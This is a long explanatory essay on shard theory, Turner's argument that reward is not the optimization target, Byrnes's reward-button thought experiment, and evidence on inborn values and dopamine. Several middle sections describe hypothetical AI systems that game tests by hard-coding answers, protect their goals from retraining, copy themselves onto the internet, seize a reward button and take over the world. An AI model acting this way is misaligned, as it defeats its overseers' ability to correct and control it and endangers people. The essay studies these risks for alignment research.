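Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with an inborn circuit that gives a reward when she is hungry and tastes sugar. She happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and takes a sip. The reward strengthens whatever led to the sip, and after enough sips she has a few reflexes, such as moving her arm towards any juice pouch in the middle of her view. She can't yet look for juice that is out of sight, because she has no model of the room.

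Self-supervised learning gradually gives the baby a world model. Suppose she now represents the juice pouch as being behind her and happens to turn round. She sees the juice and grabs it by reflex, as before, and the sugar reinforces both the turn and the grab. After many such episodes, she turns round because she thinks the juice is behind her.

Planning develops in the same way. The baby has already learned what her own movements do, because she needed this to predict what she would see next. A simple rule can then make her perform any movement she expects to bring juice into view. This will often lead to sugar, so the rule grows stronger too.

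The baby's reflexes, turning and crude planning together make up her juice *shard*, a set of decision influences built by past reinforcement and active in certain contexts. "Context" means activity in the rest of the brain, so a memory of juice can activate the shard when there is no juice in the room. Pope and Turner call the details speculative, and the sugar circuit is a simplified stand-in for whatever inborn rewards babies have.

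How well the brain picks out the thoughts that deserve credit for a reward is an open question. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview written with comments from Pope and Turner, suggests that the brain could be quite bad at this. It might strengthen everything that was active in the last 30 seconds and was not active just before. That would strengthen random twitches along with useful movements. But the twitches would be just as likely to come before something bad, so most would not last, while anything that regularly accompanied reward would. Udell therefore expects a young learner to pick up many stand-ins for reward instead of a single goal.

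### Bidding between shards

The baby will also have shards for toys and for friendly adults. If she turns towards the juice, then towards an adult, then back again, she gets neither, so learning favours settling on one plan. Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans. The juice shard makes the baby more likely to choose plans that her world model predicts will end in drinking juice, and perhaps less likely to choose others. Bidding is a metaphor, since a shard is not a separate mind, and Pope and Turner doubt that even an advanced shard has its own world model.

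Pope and Turner use bidding to explain why people mostly don't want to wirehead. The baby, now grown up and still fond of juice, might learn that a wire in her brain could stimulate the sugar-reward circuit directly. Pope and Turner think her juice shard would bid against the wire, although she should want it if her goal were reward. Her thoughts before all those sips were about juice, not about activating a reward circuit, so the rewards strengthened her interest in juice. Her world model predicts that she would drink less juice with the wire, and the shard bids against plans that lead to less juice.

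Udell applies the same reasoning to people who avoid becoming someone they would dislike. An applicant worried about her egotism might turn down the most prestigious law school because she expects it to make her worse. Someone who only wanted to satisfy a fixed set of preferences would have no reason to do this. On Udell's account, her other shards keep her away from rewards that would strengthen the egotistical one. He gives the same explanation for why most people avoid heroin.

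Some people take heroin and come to want it more than almost anything else. Shard theory can explain this, since the first doses would strengthen thoughts about the drug. But this explanation implies that a juice shard protects a person from the wire only until she tries it.

### Values that depend on the situation

Because shards are active only in certain contexts, the theory predicts that people's priorities will shift with their surroundings. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same amount to save a child far away. Pope and Turner argue that people have mostly been rewarded for helping children face to face, so seeing a child activates the relevant shard more strongly than knowing that one exists. They explain why people avoid the sweets aisle in the same way. Someone planning a shopping trip can foresee that seeing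 sweets will activate the shard that steers them towards eating sweets, so they choose a different route.

*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* (2024) finds that shard theory's emphasis on context agrees well with what psychologists know about conditioning. But it also finds that the theory doesn't address top-down influences in the brain, which might make learned values less tied to particular situations than Pope and Turner suppose. For example, a person who has decided on principle to give to distant children may keep giving without ever meeting one.

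### Reward is not the optimization target

Turner had made a more general form of the argument about the wire about six weeks earlier, in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that agents trained by reinforcement learning will not come to care mainly about reward, and that reward changes the agent and should not be read as a statement of how good an outcome is. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward, and many researchers had concluded that a capable enough agent would have reward as its goal. Turner had believed this himself while writing a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning.

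He was writing about *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes each weight in the network by

change = learning rate × reward × gradient of log π(action)

where π(action) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient measures how much the logarithm of that probability would rise if the weight rose slightly.

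Turner's essay makes the argument in words, but a small calculation shows why it works. A robot can either pick up a piece of rubbish or drive past it. Its network outputs a number z, called a logit, and the robot picks up the rubbish with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If z is 0, p is 0.5. The gradient of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, which is also 0.5. The next table shows what happens for different rewards if the robot picks up the rubbish and the learning rate is 1.

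| Reward | Change in the logit | New probability of picking up rubbish |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.73 |

The reward sets the size and direction of the change. It enters the calculation from outside as a multiplier, so the robot doesn't need a sensor for it or a concept of it.

What the robot learns to respond to depends on the rest of the network. Suppose the logit is a weighted sum of two features, both with weights of 0. The first feature is 1 when rubbish is in view, and the second is 1 when the robot expects a reward. The gradient for each weight is (1 − p) times its feature. If the robot saw the rubbish but did not expect a reward, a reward of 1 raises the first weight by 0.5 and leaves the second at 0. This makes the robot more responsive to rubbish but doesn't change how it responds to expected reward.

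Real networks are more complicated because training also changes the features. Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022, because an update can also create new computations. He now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

Some theorems prove that a learning algorithm will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, which seems to contradict Turner. He replies that they assume the agent explores far more than any real agent would. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of how good every situation is and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. If cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually spread back to the agent's current situation, and the agent would set off to get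 it. A real agent has no such table and has to learn from what it has tried, and trying everything even once would soon kill it.

### How an agent could come to want reward

The obvious objection is that a clever agent can work out where its rewards come from. If it plans ahead and chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, then reward is its goal, whatever the training algorithm did. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that picks actions by calculating their expected reward, but he doubts that any real trained system will resemble it. He thinks that whether reward is the goal of other planning systems probably depends on how much of their computation they spend searching through possible plans.

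An agent might also learn to seek reward because that goal helps across many tasks. A robot that only picks up rubbish can do well by caring about rubbish. For an agent trained to solve mazes, write sonnets and repair software, a love of sonnets would not help with the mazes, but an interest in whatever earns reward would help with all three. As the tasks become more varied, fewer other goals would do equally well on all of them. Turner conceded in the essay that broad training could strengthen thoughts about reward in this way, but replied that it selects just as strongly for agents that want to do each of the tasks. He added that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their main goal.

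Turner's other reply depends on timing. A robot that already cares about putting rubbish away will see that pressing its own reward button would make it care about the button and leave the rubbish where it is, so it won't press it. Turner expected AI systems to learn about rubbish long before they understood their own training, and to have at most a weak interest in reward by the time they did.

Language models undermine that argument, because they are trained on text about reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins. In the rubbish example, the second feature might be 1 from the start, and the reward would then strengthen both weights equally. Turner wrote in a 2025 note on the essay that he had not understood this in 2022.

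In a later reassessment, Turner finds reward-seeking more likely than he did before. A model that knows what reward is may also have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs always want it, and may act accordingly once it sees itself as a clever AI. It would probably also be easy to deliberately make a model seek reward, for instance by telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone will not produce a reward optimizer.

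Developers often find that a model has cheated, for example by writing the answers to a set of tests directly into its program. Turner calls this specification gaming, meaning that the model has found an unintended way to score well. He does not count it against his claim, because it isn't evidence that the model would choose the score over the task. The distinction is reasonable, but his claim is less reassuring than its title suggests, because the customer is left with software that doesn't work whether or not the model was pursuing reward.

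### Byrnes and the reward button

Byrnes agrees with Turner that a trained agent need not want its reward. But Turner was writing mainly about agents that learn a policy without planning, while Byrnes's brain-like AGI plans using a world model and a value function. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes argues that developers could quite easily make such an AGI want someone to press a button.

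The AGI would need to experience only a few button presses. Each would raise the value function's estimate for the situation in which a person presses it, and the AGI would then plan how to bring that situation about. Byrnes compares this to addictive drugs and to eating at a restaurant. After one delicious meal, a person can book another table and work out which bus to take when the road is closed, without thousands of practice runs.

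For this to work, he says, the AGI should already understand the world fairly well, and it must see the button being pressed, perhaps on video, so that credit assignment links the reward to the press. Other rewards, such as those for curiosity, have to be too weak to compete. People also need a record of keeping their promises. A developer could then give the AGI $100,000, promise to press the button if it made $1 billion, and spend a year checking for crimes before pressing it.

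Byrnes calls this a terrible plan because, once the AGI was capable enough, it would try to take control of the button and probably get rid of anyone who might interfere. A reader pointed out that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes replied that addicts want this because they have other drives, which the developers in his scenario would have switched off.

Even this AGI would not necessarily want reward itself. It might never think of opening the wall behind the button and joining the wires, because its value function has not learned to favour that. Byrnes thinks that if it did so once, it would want to do it again. So he and Turner agree that what an agent wants depends on which things credit assignment has linked to reward.

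Turner and Byrnes also disagree about what would happen if developers kept the reward button hidden. Turner thinks the agent could come to care about the task it was doing when the reward arrived. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to learn that seeming to do the task is enough, and to try to get a copy of itself onto the internet, where it could gain power. This disagreement matters more for safety than the one about the button, because any plan to train good values into an AI works only if something like Turner's view is true.

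### Training an AI to want diamonds

Turner described such a plan in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). He chose diamonds as the goal to avoid defining human values. The plan succeeds if the AI ends up making lots of diamonds, even if it kills everyone.

The AI starts as a large pre-trained model that already has a concept of a diamond. It learns to control a robot by imitating people, including some who are walking towards diamonds because they want them. Then its trainers reward it by the policy-gradient method for approaching a diamond. The danger at this stage is that it learns to want shiny things, or small things, or objects in general, so the trainers vary what is in front of it:

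| In front of the robot | If it approaches |
|---|---|
| A diamond | Reward |
| A sapphire | Penalty |
| Five chairs | Penalty |
| A shiny white object that is not a diamond | Penalty |
| A small object that is not a diamond | Penalty |

Turner thinks training will attach the robot's behaviour to its concept of a diamond, because that concept is the simplest thing it has that separates the first case from the others. The trainers could strengthen the effect by putting a label that reads "diamond" under the diamond. They do not have to define how pure a diamond must be, since the robot will favour typical examples, as people do. An occasional mistake with the rewards would do little harm. At this stage the robot can't cheat by hiding what it wants, because it knows nothing about its training.

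The tasks then get harder, from simulated games of chess to mazes in the real world, and each ends with a diamond. The trainers also offer gambles, punishing the AI for taking two certain diamonds and rewarding it for taking a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average. This teaches the AI to care about the expected number of diamonds. It also picks up shards for winning games, gaining power, pleasing people and, more weakly, for reward. Turner expects the diamond shard to grow strongest because a diamond was present at every reward.

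In Turner's story, the AI eventually understands its own training and sees that further updates could make it care less about diamonds. Since that would mean fewer diamonds, it takes precautions, such as restoring an earlier version of itself if its values begin to drift. It then takes over the world, resolves the conflicts between its shards, and makes diamonds.

The early part of the account is the most convincing, and researchers could test much of it on existing systems. It still depends on trainers thinking of the right comparisons. A robot that learned to approach whatever its trainers had labelled would pass every test in the table, including those designed to detect this behaviour.

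The later part has a more serious weakness. Walking up to diamonds does not teach a robot to think, so the trainers have to add chess and mazes, and those tasks also reward curiosity, good use of memory and the pursuit of power. These would help with nearly every task, just as a diamond is present at the end of each one. When the AI reflects on its conflicting shards, any of them might prevail, and Turner does not show that the diamond shard will. He lists this as an open question, along with whether a diamond shard forms and whether it survives when the AI discovers, for example, that it is running on a group of servers and isn't a robot.

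Turner finds these questions easier than those facing other alignment plans, which often require a measure of success that a superintelligent AI could not exploit. Udell is also hopeful because, under shard theory, even partial success would be valuable. If an AI acquired some human values among many strange ones, the human values would still influence its actions, and even a small share of a very large future would be worth a lot. This depends on the human values keeping their share when conflicts between shards are resolved, which Turner leaves open in his story.

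### No definition and few predictions

Pope and Turner define a shard as the computations that similar past rewards produced, but they do not say how similar the rewards have to be. If the baby also learns to reach for milk, she might have a juice shard and a milk shard, or a single two-part shard for sweet drinks. They also give no procedure for finding a shard in a brain or neural network, and no rule for how competing bids combine into a decision. Without these, it is hard to say what evidence would show that an agent has no shards.

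This makes the theory better at explaining behaviour than at predicting it. To show that it doesn't explain everything, Pope and Turner consider the made-up claim that people become timid near tall sunflowers. They say the theory rules this out because no past reward would have produced such a shard. But if people did turn out to be timid near sunflowers, a supporter could look for a cause in their childhoods. A real test would require knowing the history of rewards in advance, which is possible for an AI but hardly for a person.

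Shard theory has trouble explaining some known results. The rats that rushed to the salt lever had never had a good experience with it, so past reinforcement should have left them with a shard that avoided it. Pope and Turner mention an experiment on pigeons that seems to contradict their explanation of why people stick with failing projects. Udell adds that people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, sometimes years after making them, and the theory has no good explanation of how they do it.

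Turner's clearest prediction is about AI systems, and he will accept that he was wrong if someone publishes a system that, across varied tasks, chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70 per cent of the time. The preference must come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to seek reward, and the system must try to influence the reward signal itself. The prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong, although Turner points out that researchers have no reliable way to tell why a model acted as it did. It also tests only his claim about reward, since an agent could behave as he predicts without having anything that resembles a shard.

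Udell wrote in 2022 that shard theory would probably fail, but he thought it worth pursuing because its rivals also had little support. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that most of what was true in it had already appeared elsewhere, mainly in work on active inference. Turner came to think that experiments mattered more than further theory, and began looking for signs of shards in a network trained to solve mazes.

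## Are values inborn? Objections from genetics and psychology

Shard theory and Byrnes's model both assume that most of the cortex starts life without useful content, so genes cannot encode values in it directly. Many psychologists find this hard to accept because twin studies suggest that genes influence people's politics, religion and taste in food, and babies a few days old already seem to have social preferences.

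### Can genes find a concept?

Turner argues against inborn values in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He starts with programmers who want an AI system to value trees. The system will probably learn what a tree is, but before training nobody knows which of its circuits will represent trees. The programmers therefore can't write code in advance that rewards the system based on how many trees it thinks there are.

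Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle in specifying a fear of death, because the neurons that come to represent death probably differ from child to child. He infers that people have no inborn circuits that respond specifically to thoughts of death, family, status or cheating on a partner. The senses are an exception, because the cells that carry signals from the retina are in predictable places. Genes could connect those cells to a detector for cute faces, which could then trigger a reward.

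Turner doubts that genes could locate learned concepts by their position in the brain, even though that position may be roughly the same in most people. The brains of people born blind develop very different functional areas, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it, yet blind people still care about others. He put the chance that genes can access several mental events involving learned concepts at 4 per cent. He raised it to 8 per cent after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, then cut it to 3 after reading that pecking in chicks, which looks inborn, may develop from movements they make inside the egg.

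A cruder version of the argument is based on storage capacity. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, which would take more than 12 terabytes to store at one bit each. The genome therefore can't list every connection, but nobody claims that it does. A short program can produce a long output, and genes can also leave much of the wiring to be shaped by surroundings that every child will meet.

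Turner's critics proposed ways for genes to reach concepts indirectly. Jan Kulveit pointed out that animals had circuits for seeking food and avoiding danger long before they had a cortex. The newer parts of the brain learn to predict the signals that these older circuits send through the body. Seeing a dangerous-looking person with a weapon comes to trigger the old fear response without any gene having to locate the concept of a weapon. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed the older circuits, but asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract ideas.

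Jacob Cannell suggested that an inborn detector only has to roughly match the right concept at one stage of development. A gosling's detector for large moving things, for example, usually picks out its mother. He thought jealousy might develop when attraction fixes a person's attention on someone, and crude detectors for smiles, laughter and eye contact then pick out the moments when that someone is drawn to a rival. Turner replied that imprinting relies on things an animal can see, which genes could specify detectors for anyway. He couldn't think of any cue that would reliably indicate being cheated.

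Byrnes's thought assessors are another indirect route. If any of these proposals is right, Turner's argument proves less than the title of his essay suggests. Genes would have to act through something like a sensation or a bodily state, but the resulting values could still be numerous and quite specific. Fear of snakes may work this way. On one account, people aren't born afraid of snakes but learn to fear them more easily than most things, because their visual system directs extra attention to snake-like shapes.

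### Miller's objection from twin studies

In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory was a "Blank Slate" theory and that twin research had already refuted it. His main evidence was *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (2015), a meta-analysis by Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues that covered 17,804 traits, 2,748 publications and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49. Miller put the figure for political values at about 0.40, and also listed religious belief, moral intuitions, vegetarianism and sexual jealousy as heritable.

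Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a given population that goes with differences in their genes. Researchers can estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have practically the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. Suppose the scores of identical twins on a political questionnaire correlate at 0.6 and those of fraternal twins at 0.4. The simplest method gives

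heritability = 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4

shared environment = 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2

The remaining 0.4 covers whatever makes identical twins differ, including errors of measurement.

The method depends on assumptions that *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* sets out. One is that identical twins' surroundings are no more similar than those of fraternal twins. If they are more similar, the estimate of genetic influence is too high. Another is that people do not choose partners who resemble them. People often choose partners with similar politics and religion, which makes fraternal twins more alike and lowers the estimate.

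A heritability of 0.4 does not mean that genes determine 40 per cent of anyone's politics. Genes cause people to have two legs, but the heritability of leg number is low because most people who lack a leg lost it through accident or illness. Conversely, playing basketball is heritable, probably in large part because height is. A twin study within one country also can't detect the influence of anything that everyone there grows up with. Heritability estimates vary with the population and the method. For diseases, *Mapping the heritability of disease* (2026) found an average of 0.445 among Danish twins, compared with 0.593 in the earlier meta-analysis.

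Miller also wrote that a shared family environment typically has negligible effects. Polderman and colleagues concluded that their data were inconsistent with substantial effects of this kind, but *Missing compared to what?* (2018) reports that their average estimate was 0.17, about a third of the genetic share.

### How much of the objection survives

One of Miller's arguments does not address Turner's question. Miller said that if genes had to "scan" the adult brain to find a value, then by the same reasoning they could not build a spine or a heart. But spines and hearts develop without learning, while fear of death in the abstract requires a concept that children acquire years after birth. Turner was asking how genes could connect anything to that concept.

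Turner responded to the twin data by arguing that genes can influence a value without encoding it. Mathematical ability is heritable, for example, but early humans had little use for algebra, so evolution is unlikely to have built a circuit for it. Genes might instead change how quickly some areas of the cortex learn, or how neurons there are first connected. They could also change how rewarding a person finds an experience. A child who finds approval unusually rewarding might grow up to hold conventional opinions without having a gene for them. Pope guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values, which is almost the same figure Miller had used to argue against him.

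Miller thought shard theory implied that genes should matter less as people grow older and gain experience. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to 80 per cent in adulthood. Byrnes did not find this surprising, and gave the hypothetical example of Alice, whose inborn rewards incline her towards authoritarian ideas but who never hears any as a child. By adulthood she has met more people and read more books, and has had time to find the ideas that suit her. Inborn rewards can also change with age, as they do at puberty.

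Heritability alone cannot settle whether values are inborn, because almost every trait is heritable. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* quotes a 1976 twin study that found a "curious uniformity" in the results for abilities, personality and interests. If vegetarianism is also heritable, a trait's high heritability is poor evidence that evolution built a circuit for it.

The objection still partly succeeds. Pope and Turner describe human values as the product of reinforcement acting on crude inborn rewards, and their examples concern a child's experiences. But if genes account for around half of the differences between people, a theory of values also has to explain which inborn settings differ and what they do. Those settings would matter for AI as well, because a learner with different settings might acquire quite different values even if a developer somehow reproduced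 the rewards of a good childhood.

The reply also makes the theory harder to test. Pope said that shard theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability, although it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. The twin data can therefore neither refute nor support it. Turner did not think the learning mechanism depended on the cortex starting out random. But if the cortex turned out not to start that way, he would wonder what other complicated solutions evolution had found, and would rely less on his account of how values form.

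### Who believes in learning from scratch

Byrnes defends the learning-from-scratch assumption at length in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, which he revised in January 2026. He denies that it makes the brain a blank slate, because genes still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates. He would still call it learning from scratch if 50,000 parts of the cortex each had a different learning rule, provided no part did anything useful before it had learned. He gives this answer to Miller's evidence that genes influence wiring throughout the cortex.

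Behaviour that looks inborn can also involve learning from scratch. In Byrnes's made-up example, a bird's brainstem has an inborn standard for what a good song sounds like, and another part of the brain learns by trial and error how to produce one.

Some of his evidence is anatomical. The cortex has a broadly similar structure throughout, although different areas handle vision, language and movement. This could be because each area runs the same kind of learning algorithm on different inputs. Some brain regions also seem to mix their inputs at random on a small scale. In fruit flies, the cells thought to do this connect differently even in genetically identical animals. Any circuit that receives these mixed signals has to learn what they mean.

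However, Byrnes says that most of his confidence comes from how many facts about the brain and behaviour he can explain with this assumption. That is weaker support than an experiment, because he is judging his own explanations.

Byrnes thinks that the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, others in the connectionist tradition, which explains thinking through networks that learn, and Jeff Hawkins would probably agree with him. The closest published match he knows is *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), by George Ellis and Mark Solms. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker take the opposing view that evolution equipped the mind with many specialised modules. Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a kind of probabilistic computer program would probably also disagree with him. Byrnes finds it hard to tell what most neuroscientists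 believe, because few of them have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

One critic asked why evolution would build so little into the cortex. Animals have been seeing edges for as long as they have had eyes, and a cortex that already recognised edges would be useful sooner. Byrnes answered that a learner can have a strong inborn bias towards certain patterns and still have to learn them, as many image-recognition networks do. This answer narrows the disagreement considerably, because a strong enough bias towards a pattern is hard to distinguish from knowledge of it.

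Experience seems to shape even basic perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer than the other. When researchers tested people from 16 societies in the 1960s, American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer. San foragers in the Kalahari did not see the illusion. One explanation is that people who grow up among square-cornered buildings learn to interpret such angles as signs of depth. The result is a reason not to assume that a familiar trait is inborn, but it does not show that the visual cortex starts out empty.

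### Newborns and the hypothalamus

If the cortex has to learn everything, any useful behaviour at birth must come from elsewhere or from learning in the womb. According to *Face processing in animal models* (2024), babies turn towards faces within an hour of birth, and even towards three black squares arranged like two eyes and a mouth. Such a crude preference could come from a detector beneath the cortex.

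The cortex seems to take longer. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* (2024) compared responses to faces with responses to many other things, and found no reliable face-selective responses at 3 to 4 months but did find them from 4 to 6 months. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues favour an earlier start in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (2024), based on scans of 65 infants. But the youngest was 2.6 months old, and Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old has already been awake for 4 million seconds.

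Recent experiments with newborns are more of a challenge, because they involve social behaviour. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) showed five-day-old babies pairs of short looping videos. In the first experiment, one video showed approach and the other avoidance. In two more, one video showed a character helping and the other a character getting in the way. The babies looked longer at the friendly version in all three experiments, but not when the videos no longer showed a social interaction. In a later study, *Newborn Infants Selectively Attend to Points That Refer to Objects* (2026), Geraci and colleagues concluded that sensitivity to pointing does not depend on experience either.

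These results make it less plausible that babies are born with no preferences more social than a liking for sugar and warmth. They are less clearly evidence against the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain* (2026) describes newly hatched chicks that preferred a film of two hens moving towards each other to one of two hens moving back to back. That preference probably depends on circuits beneath the cortex, and a baby's preference might too.

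Looking longer at a helpful character is also weak evidence of valuing helpfulness. In one experiment in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026), where some characters behaved inconsistently, infants looked for 8.8 seconds at the character who had been more helpful overall and for 8.0 seconds at the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Byrnes is also cautious because respected books present a disputed claim about infants as fact. They say that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, but researchers have argued about this for decades, and babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music.

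The groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and aggression are firmer evidence that some social drives are inborn. One such circuit makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it has won, so an inborn circuit can change with experience without learning from scratch. These findings fit the detailed inborn drives that Byrnes proposes better than the crude rewards that Pope and Turner describe. In his *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes expects the same to hold for people, and traces even the desire for justice to such cells. That is a much larger inference, because a mouse can smell and hear its pups, but a person can't detect injustice directly through the senses.

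### Learning without reward

Even if the cortex does learn its values, it may not learn them mainly from reward. The 2024 review that compared shard theory with the psychology of learning notes that conditioning, in which people come to want whatever has accompanied reward, is only one kind of learning. People also remember facts and events, imitate others from infancy, and learn from what others tell them. The review suggests that most of the ideas behind long-term plans come from other people rather than from direct experience of reward.

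Deliberate control can also override a learned preference. Someone who has learned to like juice may reach for a carton, remember that it belongs to a colleague, and stop. The review cites diets and addiction as evidence that such control often fails. According to the review, experience may also matter less, relative to brain structure, than shard theory suggests, since a dog raised with the same experiences as a child would end up with quite different values.

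Pope and Turner have a partial answer, since their theory includes learning by prediction as well as by reward. A child could learn from a parent's warning that an oven is hot, and her existing aversion to pain would lead her to avoid it. This explanation works less well when parents teach a child what to want, such as to honour a god or a flag. Under shard theory, the child would value the flag because approval followed the right behaviour. But she may also have adopted the value by copying people she admired, before anyone rewarded her for it. If much of human upbringing works that way, its closest counterpart in a language model may be pre-training on human writing, which Pope and Turner treat mainly as a way of learning about the world.

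## Experiments that challenge the prediction error account, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, several laboratories have reported experiments that cast doubt on whether dopamine signals reward prediction errors during reward learning. Some conclude that dopamine signals errors about more than reward, and others that it has a different function. Much of the dispute concerns the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the evidence for reward prediction errors had looked strongest.

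### Errors about events without value

In TD learning, a dopamine burst should raise the value of whatever came just before it. Melissa Sharpe and colleagues tested this in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, using a version of Kamin's blocking experiment that at first involved no food. Rats learned that a light came before a tone. Then a clicker sounded with the light, and the tone followed as before. Because the light already predicted the tone, it should have blocked learning about the clicker. In 8 of the 16 rats, however, a laser set off a dopamine burst as the tone began.

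Later the tone came before food. When the stimulated rats then heard the clicker, they spent more time at the food port than they did during a control sound, so they had linked the clicker to the tone and the tone to food. Rats will press a lever to switch on a cue that has become valuable in itself, but these rats did so only for the tone, not for the clicker. In another of the experiments, a light came before a dopamine burst 280 times, but the rats pressed no more for it than control rats did.

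The bursts had apparently taught the rats which events follow which, without making any of those events more valuable. Sharpe and colleagues leave open the possibility that dopamine sometimes creates value. Rats from the first experiment pressed a lever that stimulated their dopamine neurons, and other work had shown that a cue can gain value if it repeatedly precedes such stimulation with no other event present.

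Triggering dopamine bursts artificially shows what dopamine can do, but not when the brain releases it. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured the natural dopamine signal in 14 rats that heard sounds in fixed pairs, A before B and C before D, with no food. Dopamine rose at every sound on the first trials and rose less as the sounds became familiar. The response to the predictable sounds, B and D, shrank faster and further than the response to A and C.

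Two control experiments make boredom an unlikely explanation for this. In five other rats, the researchers reversed the order of the sounds within each pair after training, so that B and D came without warning. The response to them returned at once. In six more rats, they swapped the partners, so that D followed A and B followed C. The response to B and D also returned, although it took a few seconds to build up. At the same recording sites, dopamine behaved as an ordinary reward prediction error once food followed one of the sounds.

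The dopamine response to A and C shrank with training. Costa and colleagues argue that this counts against a possible defense of the standard account, that new sounds are slightly rewarding because they might carry information. If that were so, the response should have grown, as the response to a cue for food does. One result fit their own account less well. In the final test, A should have made the rats expect food, because it led to B and B now led to food. The rats went to the food port more for A than for C, but their dopamine responses to the two sounds were about the same.

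### Looking back from the reward

These experiments would leave reward prediction error in place as one part of a broader signal. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, went further and argued that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens does not signal reward prediction errors at all. Their senior author, Vijay Mohan Namboodiri of the University of California, San Francisco, illustrates the idea in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* with someone who feels sick soon after eating at a new restaurant. The person thinks back over the day, settles on the restaurant as the likely cause, and avoids it afterward. A person can learn this way by remembering what came before the few events that matter, without predicting illness at every moment.

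A simplified example shows the calculation. Suppose a tone sounds 60 times an hour, and a drop of sugar water always follows three seconds later. A mouse that looks back five seconds from each drop finds the tone every time. If it looked back five seconds from a random moment, it would find the tone about one time in twelve. The difference, 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, is the tone's backward-looking contingency. Bayes' rule then turns the memory into a prediction:

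chance that sugar follows the tone = share of drops that came after the tone × (drops ÷ tones)

Here the prediction is 1 × 60/60 = 1. If the experimenter adds 60 drops at random times, only about half of the 120 drops come after the tone, but the prediction is still 0.5 × 120/60 = 1. The forward and backward measures usually rise and fall together, and adding rewards is one way to change the backward measure without changing the forward one.

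The full theory combines both measures into a net contingency and adjusts it for causes the animal already knows. The result is the *adjusted net contingency for causal relations*, or ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"). ANCCR is high for events whose causes are worth looking back for, such as food or a cue that has come to predict food. In simulations it reproduced many of the classic findings, including blocking, so Jeong and colleagues concluded that earlier experiments had tested dopamine only in cases where the two theories make the same predictions.

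### Eleven tests

Jeong and colleagues then looked for situations in which the theories make different predictions. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice with a fluorescent sensor. In the simplest experiment, mice with no experience of laboratory tasks received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The first drops are the most surprising, so TD learning predicts a large response that shrinks slightly as the mouse gets used to receiving sugar there. ANCCR predicts a response that starts low and grows. The response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not have to learn to like sugar.

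In the same recordings, dopamine responded more strongly to drops that came after longer waits, and still did so after 800 drops. A prediction error should instead be larger when a drop comes sooner than expected than when it comes late.

In most of the other tests, a cue came before the sugar:

| What the mice experienced | What conventional TD learning predicts | What dopamine did |
|---|---|---|
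| A tone, then sugar 3 seconds later | The response to the tone grows in step with licking before the sugar | The response peaked by the time this licking appeared |
| The delay grows from 3 to 9 seconds for good | A smaller response to the tone, and a dip at 3 seconds | No significant change, and no dip |
| The sugar stops | The response to the tone disappears along with the licking | The response outlasted the licking |
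| Extra sugar at random times | No change, if only the time from tone to sugar counts | The response fell, faster than when the sugar stopped |
| Two cues in a row, then sugar | The response grows first to the second cue, later to the first | Both responses grew together |

The researchers also checked whether the error moved backwards in time from the reward to the cue, as it does in the TD learning example with the light and the juice. They did not find this shift, although another laboratory had reported one earlier that year.

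Another experiment had no separate trials. A short tone sounded at unpredictable moments, and sugar always followed about three seconds later. Occasionally a second tone sounded before the sugar from the first had arrived. A conventional TD learner treats the second tone as the start of a new trial and the first tone's sugar as omitted, so its prediction error is negative. The mice's dopamine response to the second tone was weaker than usual but still positive.

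In the last test, the researchers silenced dopamine neurons from the second of two cues until the reward. TD learning predicted that the mice would learn nothing with so much of the signal gone. But every mouse learned the task, and dopamine came to respond to the first cue.

### The reply from TD learning

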